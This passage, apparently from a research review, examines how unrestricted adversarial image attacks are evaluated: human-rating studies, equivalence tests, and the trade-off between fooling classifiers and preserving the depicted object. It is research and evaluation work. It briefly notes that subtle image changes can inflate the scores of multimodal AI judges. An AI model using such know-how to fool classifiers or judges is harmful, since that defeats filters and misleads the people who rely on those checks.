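| ASR | 160 of 200: 80% (interval 74% to 85%) |
| Pass rate among successes | 130 of 160: 81% (75% to 87%) |
| Joint success rate | 130 of 200: 65% (58% to 71%) |
| Clean images, with the same question and rule | 190 of 200: 95% (91% to 97%) |

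If people judged only a sample of the successes, the paper should also give the sample size and explain how the researchers chose the sample. Herel and colleagues, for example, calculated most of their joint rates from 100 judged sentence pairs, although they measured the ASR on 1,000 attempts. In the film-review result above, a joint rate of 41.5% implies that about 43 of the 100 pairs passed. Because of sampling error alone, the true joint rate could be between about 32% and 51%.

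Each further criterion needs its own pass rate, joint rate and baseline. For example, people might name a dog in 130 images but recognise the original dog in only 70 of them. For the no-rival test, the baseline is how often people see another listed class in the clean images.

Publishing the individual answers would let readers apply a different voting rule. Brown and colleagues planned to do this for their contest by releasing every image with each judge's answer and an anonymous identifier.

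## The strictest criterion: does the image look unmodified?

Fazlija and colleagues have published all 34,600 ratings they collected, half for real photographs and half for attacked images. The ratings come from six experiments with SCOOTER, one for each attack, and all concern only whether an image looks unmodified. Three of the attacks change colours (SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). Earlier papers had described attacks of this kind as imperceptible.

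Fazlija and colleagues ran every attack on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs and against the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255. They chose a resistant network so that the attacks would need larger changes than an ordinary ResNet-50 might require. They noticed that NCF and cAdv altered colours more conspicuously in their experiments than in the sample images from the papers that introduced those attacks. They suggest that the resistant network may be responsible, or that the earlier researchers picked flattering samples.

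### What participants saw and did

Participants had to pass two tests before they rated any images. The first tested colour vision with five pictures, four with a digit hidden in a coloured pattern and one with no digit. Anyone who made a mistake was excluded. For the second, participants read an explanation of what counts as modified, then had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The team made these edits with an online photo editor instead of the attacks, so that nobody learned a particular attack's flaws in advance.

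In the main part, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack. The attacked images had all fooled the classifier. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). The images appeared one at a time, at random, so people didn't necessarily see the original of an attacked image.

Six attention checks were mixed in with the other images. Three were badly corrupted photographs that anyone should rate as modified, and three had an instruction written on them to choose a particular answer. Participants who failed two of the six were excluded.

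The team invited 128 people to the SemanticAdv experiment, and 74 were eligible in the end. Of the other 54, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 left for other reasons. The six experiments together had 346 eligible participants, with between 50 and 74 per attack.

These viewers were unusually alert. They knew that some of the images were edited, had just practised finding edits, and could earn a place on a leaderboard by rating correctly. They spent about seven seconds on each image. The instructions also defined "modified" broadly, to include social media filters, greyscale pictures, unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges. Someone scrolling through a friend's holiday photos would probably notice fewer edits and might ignore a filter.

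### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups do not differ and gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. By convention, researchers reject the assumption when p is below 0.05. A higher p-value does not show that the groups are alike, because a small study can miss even a large difference. If researchers treated a higher p-value as proof that an attack is imperceptible, they could wrongly reach that conclusion by testing too few people.

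An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose a tolerance, the largest difference they would still regard as negligible. They then assume that the true difference is larger than this and see whether the data let them reject that assumption. Since the difference could lie in either direction, they need two tests. Let d be the average rating of the real photographs minus the average rating of the attacked images, and let SE be the standard error of d, the typical size of its sampling error. With SCOOTER's tolerance of 0.2, the two test statistics are

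$$t_1 = \frac{d + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{d - 0.2}{SE}$$

A large positive t₁ rules out attacked images looking more real than photographs by over 0.2 points, and a large negative t₂ rules out photographs looking more real than attacked images by that much. The attack passes only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* works through a study of whether carrying heavy boxes changed people's mood, with a tolerance of half a point. The table gives two versions of that example and another with a larger difference, all written as positive numbers.

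| People per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.32 | −0.35 to 0.99 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.498 | A real difference, but within the tolerance |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.68 to 1.04 | A difference larger than the tolerance |

With 15 people per group, the researchers can't rule out a difference of zero or one of 0.9. With 200 per group, the same observed difference is both statistically significant and small enough to pass. To show that a difference exceeds the tolerance, as in the last row, researchers need what Lakens calls a minimum-effect test, which requires the whole interval to lie beyond the tolerance.

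### Gaps of one to almost three points

No attack came near passing.

| Attack | ASR | Average for real photographs | Average for attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.1 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.9 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 2.0 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.4 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.6 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.7 |

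The smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues had expected the more sophisticated attacks to look better, and the diffusion attacks mostly did. But SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, averaged higher than every attack except AdvPP.

The average rating of the real photographs varied with the attack they were mixed with. It was 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images and 1.03 alongside NCF's. NCF often covers the whole picture in a strong, unrealistic colour, which probably made the untouched photographs easy to recognise. The AdvPP and ACA participants also took longer, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19 for the others. So an attack can narrow the gap between real and attacked images by making people doubt the real ones, and ratings of attacked images are hard to compare across experiments. For example, SemanticAdv's images scored slightly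 higher than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

A seventh experiment tested a variant of the attack by Liu and colleagues that won the 2021 competition. The team made its images without access to the resistant ResNet-50, and only 108 of the 2,966 fooled it. Fifty people rated those images −0.52 on average and the real photographs 0.49, a gap of 1.0.

### Does failing the test prove a difference?

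The second test was meant to rule out that photographs look more real than the adversarial images by over 0.2 points. Its p-value was about 1 for all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues call this statistically significant evidence that the gap is larger than 0.2. As stated, that inference is wrong, because failing to reject an assumption does not establish it. With too few participants, even a perfect attack would fail the test.

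The conclusion is still right because the gaps are so large. The p-values also support it when converted to those of a minimum-effect test. This test uses the same statistic and boundary as the second equivalence test but the opposite tail, so the two p-values add up to 1. In the seventh experiment, the equivalence test gave 0.99985, so a test of whether the gap exceeds 0.2 gives 0.00015. For the six main attacks, the reported value of 1.000 implies a minimum-effect p-value below 0.0005. By contrast, the mood study with 15 people per group was inconclusive, because the test that failed had a p-value of 0.33, which is not strong evidence either way.

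The tolerance is easier to dispute. Fazlija and colleagues derived it from the first three experiments, which tested the colour attacks. For each experiment, they had a computer pick 50 participants at random and average their ratings of real photographs, and repeat this 50 million times. The averages varied most in the SemanticAdv experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11 around an overall average of 0.92. The choice of participants could move the average by almost 0.2, so the team decided to treat differences of that size as ordinary fluctuation.

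That makes the tolerance a measure of noise. With panels of 500, the same simulation would have produced much less noise and a much smaller tolerance, even though people's ability to notice differences would be the same. Lakens recommends basing the tolerance on what would matter in practice or in theory, such as the smallest difference that people can notice, and fixing it in advance. The team could fix it in advance only for the later experiments.

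None of this would make the attacks pass. An equivalence test cannot succeed when the observed gap is larger than the tolerance, and all seven attacks had gaps of more than one point, so they would have failed even with a one-point tolerance.

The choice of test would matter more for an attack that passed. Suppose real photographs average 0.9. If half of an attack's images scored +2 and the other half −0.2, they would also average 0.9, so the attack could pass even though people had doubts about half of its images. The two-sided tolerance could also fail an attack because its images looked too real. If a diffusion model produced crisper pictures than ImageNet's old snapshots, and people rated them half a point more real, they would not count as equivalent. A one-sided test, which checks only whether attacked images look noticeably *less* real, would suit the criterion better.

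### What nobody asked

Fazlija and colleagues never asked participants what an image showed, according to the full instructions printed in their appendix. Their definition places two conditions on what people see, but they tested only the one about whether an image looks modified.

A low rating therefore does not show that an image lost its class, since a dog in garish colours is still a dog. Ranking the attacks by rating could even give the opposite order to ranking them by label preservation. NCF has the worst ratings but leaves shapes unchanged. ACA was rated much higher, yet Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract manner. I expect more people would name the original object in NCF's images than in ACA's, but we can't tell from these data. Asking participants a second question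 on the same screen, "What does this show?", would have settled this with little extra effort.

### Eight people and a yes-or-no question

The user study in *Latent Transfer Attack* asked about the same criterion more simply. Eight people saw one image at a time and answered "original" or "modified". The set contained 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks:

| Images | Judged original |
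|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 11.5% |

GI-FGSM and P2FA change pixels directly. People caught them about as reliably as the Latent Transfer Attack.

People called clean images original 91.5% of the time, and DiffAttack's images 57% of the time. If they couldn't tell the two apart, these rates would be equal, so the right baseline for DiffAttack is 91.5%, and it falls 34.5 points short. The 57% looks like a success when compared with 50%, which the researchers give as the chance level.

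Even so, 57% is a much better result for DiffAttack than its SCOOTER average of −1.39, which lies between "probably modified" and "definitely modified". Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. In the smaller study, DiffAttack targeted ordinary networks, and fooling them may have required less visible changes. Participants in that study also saw three cruder attacks, and DiffAttack's images must have looked good beside them, whereas each SCOOTER participant saw only one attack. SCOOTER's participants had also practised spotting edits. Finally, the smaller study offered only two answers, so participants who were unsure had to pick one and may well have judged the image unmodified.

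Eight participants are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers call the study a "directional signal". It does show that people usually notice the Latent Transfer Attack, since a gap of more than 70 points from clean images is not a sampling accident. But the scores for that attack (19.0%) and GI-FGSM (19.2%) are too close for the study to rank them.

### Should an attack have to look unmodified?

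One reason to use this criterion is that researchers keep claiming their attacks meet it. Unrestricted attacks don't keep pixel changes within a small budget, so researchers who propose them need other evidence for the claim. SCOOTER's results are strong evidence against those claims.

Some attackers would need to meet this criterion. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people banned from a site who want to get one member past a face-recognition camera and the guards patrolling the entrance. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they would stop anyone whose face looked strange or covered. The disguise therefore has to fool the camera and look like an ordinary face to the guards.

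For most attackers, though, the requirement is hard to justify. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. The usual example, a subtly altered stop sign meant to make self-driving cars crash, did not persuade them, because an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Those attacks take no knowledge of machine learning and work on every classifier. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind sometimes blows signs over.

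Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example" and co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, objects on different grounds. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he calls it a "common misconception" that researchers keep changes small to make them imperceptible. He says they limit the size of changes only so that they can reuse existing labels. Since they would ideally test a classifier on every possible image, the limit should be as large as possible without changing any image's class, even if people can see the changes.

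I find this convincing for research into how classifiers fail. For security, the answer depends on who will look at the image and what they want from it. Most of the cases below come from Gilmer and colleagues, but I matched them to the criteria myself.

| Attacker's aim | Who looks at the image | What it has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Stream a boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers who want the attack to work | The fight, clearly enough to follow |
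| Post a compromising picture of a particular person | Other users of the site | The same individual |
| Send an advertisement past a spam filter | The recipient | A readable message |
| Walk past a camera and guards | Guards looking for anything odd | The look of an ordinary face |
| Unlock a stolen phone with a fake face | Nobody | Nothing |

Only the guards would object to an obvious alteration. The other attackers could use an image that every SCOOTER participant would rate as definitely modified, as long as it kept whatever the third column requires.

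SCOOTER's test is less strict than requiring a change to be undetectable in Gilmer and colleagues' sense, because participants don't compare an image with its original. It is closer to their category of "non-suspicious input", which covers anything that would look to a person like a real input and which they think some attackers need. But an image can look modified without looking suspicious. On a site where half the pictures have a filter, a moderator has no reason to suspect one with odd colours, although SCOOTER instructs participants to rate it as modified. Researchers studying a particular setting would do better to ask people in the relevant role what they would do with the image, such as whether they would report it.

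Gilmer and colleagues grant that even an attacker who doesn't need to go unnoticed can gain from being harder to notice. The attacker can more easily deny having done anything, and may be able to use the attack for longer before someone notices. This advantage grows as the attack gets harder to notice, so for such an attacker the size of the rating gap is more informative than SCOOTER's pass or fail. AdvPP's images, whose average rating is halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", could presumably be used for longer than NCF's, though far fewer of them fool the classifier.

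## Why stronger attacks tend to lose the original object

In the SCOOTER experiments, NCF fooled the classifier most often and got the worst ratings, while AdvPP got the best ratings and fooled it least often. The designers of AdvPP had already given a reason to expect such a trade-off. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, begin with the way attackers have posed the problem since Szegedy and colleagues. The attacker looks for an image x′ with a low total cost

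$$D(x') + c\,L(x')$$

where D is the distance from the original image, L is low when the classifier confidently gives the target class, and c sets how much fooling the classifier matters compared with staying close. Taking the exponential of minus the cost turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{-D(x') - c\,L(x')} = e^{-D(x')} \times e^{-c\,L(x')}$$

The factor with D is large for images close to the original, and the factor with L is large for images that the classifier assigns to the target class. After rescaling, each factor is a probability distribution over all possible images. The researchers call the first the distance distribution and the second the victim distribution, because the classifier is the victim of the attack. They show that if an attacker lowers the cost in small steps and adds random noise at each step, the resulting images follow the product of the two distributions. The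 product is large only where neither distribution is close to zero, so the attack mostly produces images from the region where they overlap.

If D is the squared L2 distance, the distance distribution is a bell curve centred on the original image. AdvPP replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the original image, so pixels may change a lot as long as the result still looks like a variation of it. In both versions, a larger c gives the classifier more weight and moves the images away from the original.

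### What the classifier accepts as a 5

How much this pull damages the original depends on which images the classifier accepts. To see what those images look like, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik drew MNIST images from the victim distribution alone, without the distance distribution. The images showed only vague outlines of digits when the network was ordinary, but legible digits when it was adversarially trained.

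An ordinary network classifies many images as a 5 that people would not, including some that look almost exactly like the original 3. A robust network avoids most of these mistakes, so the most reliable way to get it to output "5" is to draw a 5. The images it classifies as a 5 therefore overlap little with the distance distribution, and those in the overlap tend to mix both digits. When the researchers pushed 36 test digits towards the class "1", they saw traces of both the original digit and a 1 in the results. This is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' observation of animal features in attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

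Attacks that aim to fool many classifiers at once face the same difficulty. In their later paper on the concept-based attack, Zhang and colleagues note that each classifier has its own victim distribution, and that these distributions should overlap where the image contains strong visual evidence of the target class. An image that exploits one network's quirks rarely fools another, but all of them will classify a clearly drawn zebra as a zebra. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack can't achieve extremely high transferability while fully preserving the identity of the original object.

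Most papers fix an attack's strength and then report what happened to the images. For MNIST, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik instead tuned four attacks until about 90% of the attacked digits still showed their original class, then compared how often each attack made a robust network give the target class. Five people labelled the 1,800 images from each attack.

| Attack | People named the original digit | ASR |
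|---|---|---|
| PGD, a standard norm-bounded attack | 88.4% | 25.3% |
| ProbCW, with a bell curve as the distance distribution | 89.3% | 30.2% |
| stAdv, which bends the image | 90.1% | 29.4% |
| The researchers' own method | 92.6% | 100% |

When nine in ten digits must stay readable, the three older methods fool this network less than a third of the time. The new method's distance distribution covers shifted, rotated and bent versions of the digit, so more readable images are available to it. But its attack success rate (ASR) is 100% only because the procedure discards every image that fails. It then gives priority to images that another classifier still assigns to the original class. The figures therefore show that some readable images fool the network, but not how often a single draw produces one.

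The researchers also made the attacks just strong enough for nearly all the images to fool the network. At that strength, PGD changed the meaning of many digits. With ProbCW and stAdv, 0s lost their roundness and most 1s took on the shape of the target digit.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that every image the attack could produce lies on a line that starts at a photograph of a dog and runs towards a zebra. Let x be the position on the line, with the original at 0. The distance distribution is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier's loss falls steadily towards the zebra, so the other factor is $e^{cx}$. Their product is

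$$e^{-x^2/2} \times e^{cx} \propto e^{-(x-c)^2/2}$$

which is a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation 1. Raising c moves the whole bell curve towards the zebra without changing its width. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik prove an approximate version of this for diffusion models. At each step of removing noise, the attack shifts the mean of the next step in proportion to c and leaves the spread alone. The approximation treats the classifier's loss as a straight line over one small step, so a real attack need not behave this simply over a long distance.

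Now suppose that an image fools the classifier if x is above 1, and that people still recognise the dog if x is below 2. Only images between 1 and 2 meet both conditions. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the rates are

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi(c-1), \qquad \text{pass rate} = \Phi(2-c), \qquad \text{joint success rate} = \Phi(2-c) - \Phi(1-c)$$

| c | ASR | People recognise the dog | Joint success rate |
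|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 69% | 38% |
| 3 | 98% | 16% | 14% |

The joint success rate is highest when c is halfway between the two limits. An attacker who considered only the attack success rate would choose a c of 3 over 1.5 and get nearly two thirds fewer usable images. Among the images that fool the classifier, the share in which people still see a dog falls from 68% to 55% and then to 14% as c increases.

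If people apply a stricter criterion and accept only images below 1.5, perhaps because they have to recognise the individual dog, the best c falls to 1.25 and the joint success rate falls to 20%. An attack tuned for a lenient criterion will therefore do worse under a strict one than it would if it were retuned.

Making the classifier more robust raises the lower limit of the range in which an image fools the classifier and people still see a dog. If that limit rises to 1.8 and people's limit is still 2, the joint success rate can be at most 8%. If it rises to 2, the attack can still reach any attack success rate, but people won't see a dog in any of the images that succeed.

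### Turning up one attack

To test this account on real attacks, researchers have to change only an attack's strength. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik did this by varying c. Jiang and colleagues took two attacks without a carrier, a concept-based attack and an adapted version of NatADiff, and multiplied the guidance (the push towards the target class) by ten. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, added guidance towards whichever wrong class the classifier currently ranked highest.

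| Attack | Strength | Effect on the classifier | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | c = 5, 10, 20 | ASR 84.5%, 88.4%, 91.3% | People picked the wrong image as edited in 31.2%, 28.3%, 25.4% of pairs |
| Concept-based, no carrier | Guidance 0.5, 5 | ASR 93.3%, 100% | Similarity 0.953, 0.793 |
| Adapted NatADiff | Guidance 0.5, 5 | ASR 31.8%, 98.8% | Similarity 0.941, 0.746 |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues | Guidance 0, 1.5, 2.5 | Accuracy 12.1%, 7.9%, 6.1% | FID 59.6, 63.0, 67.4 (lower is better) |

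In all four rows, the stronger setting fooled the classifier more often and scored worse on the image measure. Only the AdvPP row uses human judgements, and people judged whether the change was noticeable, not whether the image still showed its original class. They saw the original beside the attacked image and had ten seconds to pick the edited one, so 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. With 1,000 images at each setting, sampling error could explain either 2.9-point drop but is unlikely to explain the whole 5.8-point drop.

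The similarity scores in the next two rows come from software that compares the object before and after the attack, with 1 meaning no difference. For adapted NatADiff, the fall from 0.941 to 0.746 probably understates the damage, because the average excludes pairs in which the attack made the object unrecognisable to the software. It covers only the pairs where the software found the object in both the attacked and unattacked pictures, which were 409 of the 600 (68%) at the ordinary strength and 306 (51%) at the higher one.

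Many pairs were also missing because NatADiff was built to attack whole classes, and the adapted version often failed to draw the particular candle or teapot it was asked for. Of the 191 pairs missing at the ordinary strength, 157 had no detectable object even in the unattacked picture, and the other 34 lacked one only in the attacked version. Jiang and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the higher strength. If the unattacked pictures were the same at both strengths, 443 of them showed the object, and the number that lost it under attack rose from 34 (8%) to 137 (31%) at the higher strength.

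The concept-based attack gives a cleaner comparison because it starts from an existing picture of the object. Increasing the guidance tenfold raised its ASR by less than seven points and lowered similarity by 0.16. The object's outline hardly changed, so most of the damage was to its appearance. One likely reason similarity fell so much for such a small gain in ASR is that the attack rescales every push to the same size, even after the classifier has started giving the target class, so it keeps changing a picture that already fools the classifier.

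An attack can avoid losing the original object by stopping once it fools the classifier. For MNIST, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik chose a loss that drops to zero as soon as the target class is ahead, to reduce what they call the target's "shadow" in the image. Chen, Cheng and colleagues end the search at each step once the classifier is wrong.

The damage to the original object can grow even when the ASR stays the same. The concept-based attack of Zhang and colleagues generates ten candidates for each pair of object and target class, and keeps one for which the classifier ranks the target class as high as possible. If several tie, a conservative rule picks the one with the lowest probability for the target class, and an aggressive rule picks the one with the highest. Both rules gave an ASR of 97.82%, but annotators accepted 96.5% of the conservative choices as the same item and only 88.1% of the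 aggressive ones. The aggressive choices transferred better. DenseNet-161, a classifier the attack had not used, ranked the target class in its top five for 11.5% of them, compared with 3.9% of the conservative ones.

### Pushing harder or searching better

In the last row of the table, accuracy is an average over eleven classifiers under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of a whole set of images with those of reference photographs. It doesn't measure class or identity, so a set of natural-looking zebras made from dogs could score well. However, Chen, Cheng and colleagues say that strong guidance can introduce features of the competing class.

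Their attack can also become stronger with almost no increase in FID. It has no access to the classifier's internals, so it submits trial images and uses the probabilities the classifier returns. Without guidance, raising the limit from 60 to 120 trials per step cut the classifiers' accuracy from 21.3% to 12.1%, while FID rose from 59.4 to 59.6. Another variant searches for a small change to the numerical form of the text prompt that helps the attack. Across six versions of the attack, this variant lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7.

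These improvements come from a better search, not from moving images further from the original. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a better search finds a direction in which images fool the classifier from 0.5 onwards instead of 1, while people's limit stays at 2. The best joint success rate then rises from 38% to 55%. Strengthening an attack by moving further from the original makes the original object harder to recognize, but an attack that uses the same distance better can both fool the classifier more often and preserve the object more often.

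### Comparisons between attacks

SCOOTER concludes that a high attack success rate (ASR) does not go along with high imperceptibility. Its results suggest that the two are negatively related, which is a stronger claim than that they are unrelated. For the six main attacks, the rank correlation between the ASR and the average rating of the attacked images is about −0.83, on a scale from 1 (identical orderings) to −1 (reversed orderings). This means that the attacks that fooled the classifier more often mostly produced worse-looking images.

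SCOOTER's data suggest a trade-off but don't establish one. The correlation is based on only six points, and if ASR and ratings were unrelated, one at least this far from zero would still occur about 6% of the time. When the gap between real and attacked images replaces the average rating, the correlation weakens to −0.71, and one at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

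The resistant classifier may explain much of the pattern. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik measured an ASR of 94.2% for NCF and 84.5% to 91.3% for AdvPP. On SCOOTER's resistant ResNet-50, NCF still reached 92.2%, but AdvPP reached only 8.1%. The images and possibly the settings differed, but the contrast makes sense if AdvPP stays fairly close to the original image and fooling a resistant network requires a larger change.

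A comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests the opposite. The table lists each method's targeted ASR and the share of its images that annotators judged to show the "same item" as the original. The last column gives the range of joint success rates possible given those two figures, assuming the user study covered all 780 images per method.

| Method | Targeted ASR | Judged the same item | Possible joint success rate |
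|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.15% | 0.19 | 0% to 1% |
| ACA | 6.03% | 0.28 | 0% to 6% |
| DiffAttack | 84.23% | 0.76 | 60% to 76% |
| ProbAttack (AdvPP) | 59.23% | 0.80 | 40% to 59% |
| Concept-based, conservative | 97.82% | 0.97 | 94% to 97% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.82% | 0.88 | 86% to 88% |

If the concept-based attack counts once, the five methods show a rank correlation of +0.9 between how often they fooled the classifier and how well they preserved the object.

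Part of this comes from the instructions, which told annotators to answer no if there was "a clear and noticeable color difference that affects recognizing the item". NCF changes only colour, so a bright green corgi could fail this test even if everyone could see that it was a corgi. NCF also recolours the picture heavily whether or not it reaches the target class, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean that an attack changes images only slightly.

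The two correlations are compatible because neither measures the effect of strengthening a single attack. Different methods change different things about a picture, and a better method can score higher on both measures. AdvPP at a c of 20 had almost the same ASR on an ordinary ResNet-50 as ACE, another colour attack (91.3% against 91.2%), but people wrongly picked the original as the edited image in 25.4% of AdvPP's pairs and only 11.2% of ACE's. Within each method, strengthening the attack can still make the edits easier to spot, as the three settings of AdvPP suggest.

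### Any picture of the same dog

One proposed way around the trade-off is to widen the distance distribution. ProbAttack fine-tunes its diffusion model on a single photograph, while the concept-based attack uses 30 pictures of the same corgi. With the wider distribution, any new picture of that corgi counts as close, and some of those pictures are much nearer to images the classifier assigns to the target class.

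Zhang and colleagues used a c of 30 and ten candidates for both methods, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the wider distribution. With one candidate per pair, the ASR was 26.0% for ProbAttack and 81.4% for the concept-based attack. With ten, the rates were 59.2% and 97.8%. If every ProbAttack candidate had an independent 26% chance of success, ten candidates would have included a success for about 95% of pairs. The actual 59% suggests that many pairs had almost no overlap to draw from.

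The researchers estimated the statistical distance between the two distributions. For all 26 objects, the distance was smaller on average with the wider distribution. This helps explain the higher ASR, but it can't show that the images still depict the corgi, because a distribution wide enough to include zebras would overlap even more with the class "zebra". The evidence that the original object is still recognizable is that annotators accepted 97% of the conservative images.

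In the one-dimensional example, this approach raises the human limit. Suppose people who no longer expect the original photograph accept anything up to 4 instead of 2. With a c of 2.5, the ASR is 93% and the joint success rate is 87%. The attack does better because "original" now refers to the dog instead of the photograph.

Some attackers lose nothing if the background changes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone selling a prohibited item online, who needs buyers to recognise a particular knife or firearm but doesn't care about the background. But a new picture of the same person in another room doesn't help someone who wants to post a particular compromising photograph. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a user has to keep the background and viewpoint fixed, the overlap may again be too small, which brings back the original problem.

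### A second object to alter

The carrier attack doesn't change the human limit for the dog, but it adds another place to make changes. Jiang and colleagues attribute the benefit to rescaling, which gives every push the same total size. Suppose the classifier's pull has size 3 on the dog and size 4 on the rest of the picture. Sizes of separate regions combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total is 5, and the push on the dog is 3/5, or 60%, of the full size. If a carrier adds a pull of size 12, the total becomes 13 and the push on the dog falls to 3/13, or 23%.

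The calculation assumes that adding a carrier doesn't change the pull on the dog itself, which may not be true in a real scene. Jiang and colleagues also note that a smaller push doesn't guarantee a better-preserved dog. They tested this with the guidance at ten times its usual strength. The attack success rate was 100% with and without a carrier, but the similarity score was 0.793 without one and 0.935 when they pasted the object into a scene with a Target Carrier.

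The reported score for scenes with a repainted background is 0.981. This matches the score at the ordinary strength to four decimal places, although the overlap between the object's outlines before and after the attack fell from 0.993 to 0.970. Such an exact match would be a surprising coincidence, so the score for the pasted scenes is safer to rely on.

The high-strength test used only Target Carriers, so its images do not meet the no-rival criterion. Non-Target Carriers avoid this problem but rarely fool other classifiers. At the ordinary strength, they also helped to preserve the object. In pasted scenes, similarity was 0.986 with them and 0.953 without a carrier, and the attack success rate was 96.5% with them and 93.3% without.

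## Can software replace the human judges?

A SCOOTER study, which tests one attack with human annotators, costs about £215 ($293). Fazlija and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, could rate 2,966 attacked images for about $4.90. Some attacks also try dozens of versions of a picture before selecting one, and human annotators are too slow to check them all.

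An attacked image may also fool a second classifier used to check whether it still shows its original class. Fazlija and colleagues ran their attacked images, all of which had fooled a resistant ResNet-50, through four other classifiers. One of these, Swin-L, correctly classified 98.6% of the original photographs, 91.4% of NCF's images and 36.3% of ACA's. Used as a judge, Swin-L would therefore pass 36% of ACA's images. The other 64% could be images that no longer show the object, or images that show it clearly but fool Swin-L too. A researcher couldn't tell which from Swin-L's answers, because they would be wrong in both cases.

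A software judge can also be too lenient. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that subtle image changes designed to fool AI judges can raise the scores they give (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, 2026). An attack aimed at a classifier should be less likely to cause this error, unless it also uses the judge.

### Similarity scores

The automatic measures that need the least computing compare the attacked picture with the original. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. It turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and the CLIP score measures how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Identical pictures score 1. DINO similarity works the same way but uses a network trained on pictures without captions or labels. LPIPS compares how the two pictures activate an image-recognition network, using weights fitted to people's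 judgements of similarity. Lower LPIPS values mean more similar pictures.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attacks, the colour attack NCF had the highest CLIP score, 0.873, but annotators judged that only 18.6% of its images showed the same item, the lowest share of any attack. The conservative version of the concept-based attack had a lower CLIP score, 0.828, but annotators judged that 97% of its images showed the same item.

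For NCF, the CLIP score may be a better guide than the annotators to whether the picture still shows a corgi, because the annotators had to reject images with clear colour differences. The concept-based result is stronger evidence against CLIP. That attack puts the corgi in a new pose and setting, which lowers the similarity of the whole picture even if the dog is unmistakable.

NCF also scores highest on DINO similarity. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) reports values of 0.95 to 0.96 for NCF, 0.63 to 0.76 for DiffAttack and 0.51 to 0.53 for ACA. To turn these scores into a pass rate, a researcher would have to choose a threshold above which an image counts as still showing its original class, and no single threshold will work. If the original image shows a dog in a meadow, a natural-looking zebra in that meadow could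 easily score higher than the same dog in a kitchen. Tramèr and colleagues' proof about distance measures applies here too.

Fazlija and colleagues combined eight image metrics into one ranking of their six attacks. For each metric, the best attack got five points and the worst got none. NCF came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people had rated its images the least real. AdvPP, whose images people had rated the most real, got 17, and ACA got 11.

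Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. Several of the metrics compare the full set of attacked images with the full set of photographs. One of them, a Fréchet distance closely related to FID, was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP (lower is better). The researchers used every image that fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for NCF but only 241 for AdvPP. Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small samples, and 241 pictures can't match the variety of nearly 3,000 photographs. NCF probably scored well partly because it fooled the classifier so often.

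Metrics that compare each attacked image with its own original avoid this problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS, against the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

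Noisy human ratings explain some of these low figures, since NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average. They don't explain the low figure for AdvPP, where the best of the 15 metrics reached a correlation of only 0.10 even though each image had about ten ratings. But all these ratings measure whether an image looks modified, so they don't show how well the metrics would detect when an image has lost its original class.

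### Asking a vision-language model

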